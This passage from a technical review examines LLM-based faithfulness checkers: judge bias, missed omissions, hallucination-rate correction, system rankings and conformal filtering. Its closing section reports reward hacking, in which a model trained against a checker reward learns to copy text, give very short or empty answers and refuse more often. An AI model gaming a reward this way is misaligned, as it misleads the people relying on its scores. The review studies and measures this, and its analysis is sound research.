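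Changing the prompt helped only partly. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2, although the same instruction helped when the swapped answer was more plausible.

Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable models still have the problem. This is true of larger models, which were sometimes worse than smaller ones in the same family. But GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 lost far less than the ordinary one. *Task Matters* (2025) goes further and warns that GPT-5.2 may be more biased as a judge. The warning is based on how GPT-5.2 handles conflicting information in other tasks, which is weaker evidence than a test of its verdicts.

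The swapped references were short and often absurd, so the results may not carry over to summaries, where a whole document supports the false statement. Neither experiment included a small checker. Small models store fewer facts, so they may be less prone to this error, but this is untested. Users who check summaries of fiction, revised policies or disputed claims should try their judge on a few sources that contradict common knowledge.

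### What the output leaves out

Faithfulness checkers also miss important omissions, because they score only the claims that the output makes. *CHI* (2026) describes a bank summary that reports a rise in net interest income but leaves out the money set aside for bad loans. MiniCheck gives it a perfect 1.0. That score is correct by the "according to" test, since the source supports every sentence, but the summary could still badly mislead an investor.

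A system can therefore improve its faithfulness score by saying less. To measure this, one needs a complete list of what the output should have said, and most sources don't come with one. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, found such lists in Formula 1 timing data, where a program can work out every relevant fact about a decision, such as when each driver stopped for tyres and what it gained. Six language models explained racing decisions from these data. Santillana scored each model on

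precision = supported claims / all claims made

coverage = relevant facts correctly stated / all relevant facts

and combined them in an F1 score. These are the results in Portuguese:

| Model | Precision | Coverage | F1 | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
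| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

Grok 4.3, the most precise model, has the lowest F1 score, and the least precise model has the highest. Grok 4.3's last place means little, because five of the six F1 scores are within 0.04 of one another and it came first in English with 0.858. The mismatch between the precision and F1 rankings is more reliable. It appears in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and more weakly in weather forecasts, which contain fewer facts to leave out.

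Average coverage in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47 when the models were asked to state every supportable fact, and Grok 4.3's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Santillana takes this as evidence that the original prompt wasn't to blame. But it is strange for coverage to drop that much when models are asked to say more. The paper warns that the program that extracts claims can record zero coverage when it fails, and that this once reversed a ranking until the answers were scored again.

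### Finding omissions

Judges can still miss omissions even though they can read the source as well as the output. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed one fact from some notes of medical consultations and added or altered one in others, then tested eight versions of a judge based on a GPT model. The judges scored a note with an added or altered fact below the intact version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. This gap is serious for medicine because omissions made up more than half of the errors in three earlier audits of AI-written notes.

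Asking explicitly about missing information, taking eight votes and optimising the prompt automatically all failed to produce a usable detector. Reversing the usual check did help. The judge first lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note, so the claims come from the source and are checked against the output. The table shows how often each method flagged notes.

| Method | Notes with an omission | Complete notes |
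|---|---|---|
| Best scored judge without a fact list | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Simple list of about 62 facts, adjusted threshold | 20.9% | 10.0% |
| Separate steps to list, filter and check facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. The single prompt had an advantage over the ordinary judges because it could reason at length. Without this, it did hardly better than guessing. Both of the better methods failed when a fact was missing from one section of the note but still appeared in another, for example when it was missing from the examination findings but still in the diagnosis.

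Checking for omissions is harder than ordinary faithfulness checking because a method has to identify which facts belong in the output. A good note leaves out most of what people say in a consultation, so the simple list flagged 98.7% of the complete notes before Fox and colleagues adjusted its threshold. *OmitEHR* (2026) uses a separate prediction step, trained on clinicians' past summaries, to estimate how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence of a patient's record. A second step checks whether the new summary covers the important sentences, and the user decides how many to check.

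Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, take a different approach that never searches the summary for the fact. They change one fact in the source, for instance from "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and measure how much less likely a language model then finds the same summary:

change = mean log-probability given the original source − mean log-probability given the altered source

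If a summary mentions a fact, altering that fact in the source should change the summary's log-probability a lot. On 80 matched pairs of summaries, the size of this change separated summaries with the fact from those without it with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the model. The best comparison method, an entailment model, reached 0.64. But rewording the source without altering the fact also changes the log-probability. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted that effect, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. Much of the apparent success therefore came from shared wording, which also misleads ordinary checkers.

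### Long documents, other languages and specialist fields

Checkers are less reliable on long sources, partly because of how the sources are split into chunks. Mujahid and colleagues scored human-written summaries of court judgments, which averaged about 10,800 tokens, and science fiction stories, which averaged about 6,100. For each summary sentence, they gave the checkers short passages retrieved from the source. AlignScore's average for the legal summaries rose from 0.36 when the passage was a single sentence to 0.64 when it also included two sentences on either side. Scores from the convolution version of SummaC, which compares single sentences anyway, hardly changed.

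The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck can read the whole document, which helped it far more. Its average score rose from 0.60 with five-sentence passages to 0.84 with the full text on the legal summaries, and from 0.19 to 0.56 on the fiction. Nobody labelled these summaries for faithfulness, so the higher scores don't prove that its verdicts were better. But the people who wrote the summaries had the full text, and most of what they wrote about the stories was probably supported. Sentences that condensed a large part of the source remained difficult in both collections, especially for AlignScore.

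Outside English, there is less evidence about checkers than about other kinds of detector. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reads the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. On HaluEval with one such model, it scored 98.4% in English, 96.2% in French and 78.5% in Amharic. More encouragingly, *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports that in languages with little training data, detection usually declines much less than the models' ability to answer correctly. We can't infer much from either result about a model such as MiniCheck, because it has to understand the source and the claim from the text alone.

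The most direct remedy is to train the checker on the target language. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* generated synthetic errors in 215 languages and trained word-level detectors for 30 European ones. The detectors flagged the most answers in Icelandic, up to 60% for a small model. The model may well be worse in Icelandic, but a detector that is weaker in Icelandic would also raise more false alarms, so we can't tell from the rate alone how much of it is due to the model's errors.

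Specialist text is harder to check because it uses unfamiliar terms and different errors matter. *Faithful by Design* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.30 between entailment scores for summaries of clinical trials and people's faithfulness ratings. With 51 rated summaries, the true correlation could be anywhere from near zero to about 0.5. The scores were least informative about unsupported claims, which they are meant to detect.

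*ReEvalMed* (2025) tested whether metrics could distinguish clinically significant errors from trivial ones in medical reports. AlignScore had the lowest overall result. Neither it nor the other checkers were trained to make that distinction, since their labels show only whether the source supports a claim. A wrong dose and a slightly wrong date are both labeled unsupported, so a hospital that uses a checker needs another way to decide which flags a doctor should read first.

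## From verdicts on claims to a system's hallucination rate

People who compare summarising or question-answering systems usually look at one number for each system, the share of its claims that a checker rejects. That share includes the checker's false alarms and leaves out the errors it misses:

measured rate = true negative rate × true rate + (1 − true positive rate) × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the unsupported claims that the checker catches, and the second is the supported claims that it wrongly flags. The checker from the invented example at the start has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.6. If 2% of one system's claims are unsupported, its measured rate is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 11%. If 10% of a second system's claims are unsupported, its measured rate is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 15%. The second system makes unsupported claims five times as often,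 but its measured rate is only about 1.4 times as high.

Rearranging the formula shows why:

measured rate = (1 − true positive rate) + (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1) × true rate

For this checker, the measured rate is 0.1 + 0.5 × the true rate. A perfectly faithful system would still have a measured rate of 10%, and the measured difference between any two systems would be half the true difference. The multiplier equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so any checker with a balanced accuracy of 0.75 halves the differences.

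The measured rate is too high when the checker makes more false alarms than missed errors, and too low when it makes fewer. This checker's measured rate is correct only when the true rate is 20%, where false alarms and missed errors each amount to 8% of all claims. The checker overstates lower rates and understates higher ones.

### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction:

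true rate = [measured rate − (1 − true positive rate)] / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

The correction turns the measured rates of 11% and 15% back into 2% and 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The correction is very sensitive to the checker's error rates, which must be estimated from human-labelled claims. If the true positive rate were 0.92 instead of 0.90, a measured 11% would mean a true rate of 5.8%. If it were 0.88, the corrected rate would be −2%, which is impossible. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this uncertainty. It implies that with 200 labelled supported claims, the corrected rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage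 points, however many claims the checker scores. If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen claims from the system, the margin would be about 2 points without using a checker.

Running the checker on more text therefore doesn't solve the problem. *The RAT* (2026), which presents a statistical model for evaluating retrieval-based systems, describes adding up to 5,000 verdicts from a judge to 200 human-labelled examples. It warns that the extra verdicts may not make the estimate much more certain if the judge is poorly calibrated. The correction fails completely when a judge flags nothing, as happened with one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026). If the judge misses most errors, a measured rate of zero provides almost no information about the true rate.

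### When error rates differ between systems

The correction also assumes that the checker makes mistakes at the same rates on every system's output. Suppose two systems both have a true hallucination rate of 5%, but one copies its sources closely and the other paraphrases them, which causes more false alarms. The checker's true positive rate is 0.95 for the first and 0.85 for the second, and its true negative rate is 0.6 for both. The measured hallucination rates are 7.8% and 17.3%. Correcting both with the average true positive rate of 0.9 gives −4.5% and 14.5%. Although the true rates are equal, the correction doubles the measured gap from 9.5 to 19 percentage points because it divides by 0.5 (0.9 + 0.6 − 1).

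Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this in real data. Two judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Mistral Large was barely better than chance at marking Gemma's answers but much better at marking Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

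A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human labels for each system and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human-labelled rate in the sample + λ × (measured rate on all claims − measured rate in the sample)

The weight λ is close to zero for a weak judge, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, at 14.9 points. The gain over human labels alone can also be small. With 300 labelled claims and a true rate of 10%, human labels alone give a margin of error of 3.4 points. Unlimited verdicts from the checker in the invented example would reduce it only to about 3.1.

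### Five evaluators on the same claims

Godbole and Jia measured how much these problems matter for faithfulness. They took the two GPT judges and three MiniCheck models from their word-overlap test and ran them on LLM-AggreFact, splitting RAGTruth into four datasets for a total of 14. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had almost the same average balanced accuracy, 76.9% and 76.7%. But on five datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

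Overlap is low partly because errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and two checkers catch the same 60 of them. Each also flags a random 10% of the 900 supported claims. The checkers agree on every real error, but only about 30% of the claims flagged by either are flagged by both. Someone who reads flagged claims to learn what a system gets wrong will therefore get a different impression from each checker.

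Checkers with similar balanced accuracy can also differ in which mistake they make more often. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo wrongly rejected 31.5% of the supported claims and passed 46.9% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rejected 46.8% and passed 33.2%.

The next table shows how such differences affect the hallucination rate of one of the six systems that summarised media interviews in TofuEval. People labelled 19.2% of this system's claims as unsupported, and 49.0% of its summaries had at least one such claim. The true positive and true negative rates are for the whole dataset.

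| Evaluator | True positive rate | True negative rate | Claims flagged | Summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.3% | 40.7% | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.3% | 42.4% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 91.6% | 52.5% | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 81.7% | 55.1% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 74.9% | 62.7% | 31.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RBTA have nearly equal balanced accuracy here, but GPT-4-turbo's estimate is a third of the true claim-level hallucination rate, while MiniCheck-RBTA's is more than one and a half times that rate. The formula predicts both errors. With these true positive and true negative rates, GPT-4-turbo understates any hallucination rate above about 6%, and MiniCheck-RBTA overstates any rate below about 40%.

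The errors for whole summaries are about twice as large, because one flagged claim is enough to fail a summary. If a summary has three sentences and errors are independent, a claim rate of 19.2% means that 47% of summaries contain an error, while a claim rate of 6.3% means that 18% do. The 13-point gap between claim rates becomes a 29-point gap between summary rates.

The direction of the error also changes between datasets. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B understated the rates of all three systems in REVEAL, where most claims are unsupported, and overstated those of all six systems answering questions in RAGTruth, where few are. On ExpertQA, the direction varied between systems. People labelled 20.3% of claims unsupported when GPT-4 retrieved passages before answering, and 22.1% when it answered first and a Google search then supplied the evidence. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged 18.7% of the first group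 and 74.8% of the second, so it must have flagged at most 23% of the supported claims in the first group and at least 68% in the second. ExpertQA's doubtful labels may explain some of this difference, but no single correction applied to both systems could make their rates match those labels.

### How often the ranking is wrong

An evaluator can estimate hallucination rates incorrectly and still rank systems correctly. To test this, Godbole and Jia compared every pair of systems in the eight datasets with outputs from at least six systems. They ran a standard significance test on each pair, once with the human labels and once with each evaluator's verdicts. A pair counted as wrong if only one of the two tests found a significant difference. On average, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of pairs wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B got 20%.

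Neither of them reversed a significant difference. The paper says that none of the evaluators did, but its appendix lists one reversal, by MiniCheck-RBTA on RAGTruth's answers to questions. The usual mistakes were finding significant differences that the labels didn't show or missing ones that they did. The six systems summarising interviews had true rates between 18.6% and 20.4%, and none of the 15 pairs differed significantly, but GPT-4-turbo found five significant differences. On summaries of council meetings, the labels showed five significant differences and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B found none of them.

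A checker's ranking of systems is therefore better evidence than the hallucination rates it reports, but mainly when the gaps between systems are large. This applies to any leaderboard that publishes uncorrected rates, as Vectara's does.

### Tuning and adjusting on a labelled sample

Godbole and Jia tried three ways of making Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's rates more accurate on RAGTruth. For each, they used one system's labelled claims to set up the method, then estimated the rates of the other five systems. "Correction" applies the formula above. "Matched rate" uses the threshold that brings the measured rate as close as possible to the human-labelled rate. The last method uses the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy. The table gives the error in percentage points, averaged over using each of the six systems as the labelled one.

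| Texts | No change | Correction | Matched rate | Highest balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Texts from records | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Matching the rate was the only method that always helped. The correction mostly failed because some of the labelled systems made very few errors. Only 0.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries were unsupported, too few to estimate a true negative rate. Basing the correction on that system raised the average error from 4.5 to 65.6 points. With Llama 2 13B, which had 9.6% unsupported claims, the correction lowered the error from 3.5 to 1.8. Godbole and Jia advise against basing the correction on the system with the fewest errors.

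Tuning for balanced accuracy made the estimated hallucination rates worse on all four kinds of text. Most claims are supported, so false alarms make up most of the measured rate, and the tuning can add to them. Suppose a new threshold raises the true negative rate from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers the true positive rate from 0.9 to 0.8. Balanced accuracy improves from 0.75 to 0.80, but for a system with a true hallucination rate of 2%, the measured rate rises from 11% to 21%.

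Choosing a threshold so that the measured rate matches the labelled rate makes false alarms and missed errors cancel out, but only for systems whose true rate is near that of the labelled system. In the invented example, a lower threshold might catch 50 of the 100 unsupported claims and wrongly flag 50 of the 900 supported ones, giving the correct rate of 10%. With the same threshold, a true rate of 2% would be measured as 6.4%, and a true rate of 20% as 14.4%. The method improves the general level of the rates but still understates the differences between systems.

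### Choosing a checker for a new domain

These results suggest a procedure for someone with their own documents and several systems to compare.

1. Draw a random sample of claims from each system, on the documents it will handle in practice. Two people label them without seeing any checker's verdict and set aside the claims whose label is debatable, as Seo and colleagues did in their audit.
2. Make sure there are enough unsupported claims. At a true rate of 2%, a sample of 300 has about six, so people need to find more. They can look among claims that any of the candidate checkers flagged, but this makes the true negative rates look too high, because errors that every candidate missed never enter the sample.
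3. Run each candidate and calculate its true positive and true negative rates separately for each system, with intervals. Fiedler recommends reporting how much the sum of the two rates differs between systems. A clear difference rules out a shared correction, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In Fiedler's mathematics test, where the differences were within chance, the shared correction still found a gap between two equally accurate models.
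4. Read the claims on which the candidates disagree, especially loose paraphrases and claims that combine distant parts of the source.
5. Set the threshold for the intended use. To track a rate, match it to the labels. To compare systems, estimate each one from its own labelled claims, and use the checker only to narrow the interval.
6. Repeat the labelling when the model, the prompt or the kind of document changes.

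### Ranking, blocking and training

For ranking good systems, false alarms matter far more than missed errors. If a system hallucinates 2% of its claims, lowering the checker's true positive rate (the share of supported claims it accepts) by one point for that system raises the measured hallucination rate by 0.98 points, while raising its true negative rate (the share of hallucinated claims it flags) by one point adds only 0.02. False alarms do little harm to a ranking if they are equally common for every system, so a checker whose true positive rate is steady across systems is better than one whose rate is higher but varies between them.

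When a service uses a checker to block answers, missed errors reach users and false alarms withhold good answers. If the checker correctly passes 90% of faithful sentences (a true positive rate of 0.9) and its mistakes are independent, a faithful answer of eight sentences passes only 43% of the time. Removing only the flagged sentences discards less faithful text than blocking the whole answer, but the remaining text may no longer answer the question.

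Conformal filtering uses labelled examples to choose the threshold for such removals. For each example, it finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is supported. It then picks a threshold high enough for, say, 95% of the examples. If new questions resemble the labelled ones, at least 95% of filtered answers should contain no unsupported claim.

Meeting the guarantee can require removing most claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied it to questions that may need several searches. At the 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of answers had no unsupported claim, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% without filtering. But only 4% to 31% of claims survived, and only 10% to 51% of answers had any text left. Rehman and Yeh scored claims by similarity to the retrieved text, and a trained checker might keep more. They also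 had only 30 labelled questions for each test, so under the usual rule, a 95% target requires the strictest threshold that any of the 30 needed.

Empty answers count as fully supported, so *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) separates them:

share fully supported = share empty + share not empty × share of non-empty answers that are fully supported

If a filter leaves 90% of answers empty and empty answers count as fully supported, a system can score 96% fully supported even though only 60% of the non-empty answers users see are free of unsupported claims.

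Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that the guarantee also breaks when new questions differ from the labelled ones or when distracting material is present. They also found that small entailment models matched or beat prompted language models at the scoring, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

Training a model against a checker makes the checker's weaknesses matter more, because the model can learn to exploit them. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B classified as supported. They also tried two common safeguards, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for copying. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of questions that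 need long answers. The last column measures how often the expected facts appear in the answer.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward with drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward with copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

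With the reward alone, the model learned to write very short answers made mostly of copied text. Copying pays because a copied sentence is nearly always supported:

reward = support rate of own sentences + share copied × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of own sentences)

Even a perfect checker would reward copying, because copied sentences are more often supported. In RAGTruth's human labels, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. The penalties also led the model to refuse to answer and to write sentences so empty that the checker accepted them with only the question as evidence.

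Pham and colleagues' own method gives credit to a sentence only if the passages support it, less than half of it is copied, and the question alone doesn't support it. It also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so a copied sentence gets no credit for good sentences around it. Across four models and five test sets, the median error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. These figures come from evaluators that weren't used in training. People also judged 24.8% of the sentences in one model's answers to be unsupported, down from 33.2% before training. However, the trained models refuse less often even when the passages don't contain the answer.

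A checker's reward can also work when it is tied to correct answers. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) used HHEM-2.1 to score each sentence of a small model's reasoning. A sentence earned its own reward only if the final answer was correct. When HHEM found an unsupported sentence, the model tried again from that point. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a separate judge rated 79.8% of answers faithful, up from 66.2%, and answer accuracy rose from 44.9 to 62.3 F1.

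Training needs verdicts on many sampled answers, so small checkers will probably remain attractive as rewards. A developer who uses one should evaluate the trained model with a different checker and with human labels, and should track copying, answer length and refusals during training.
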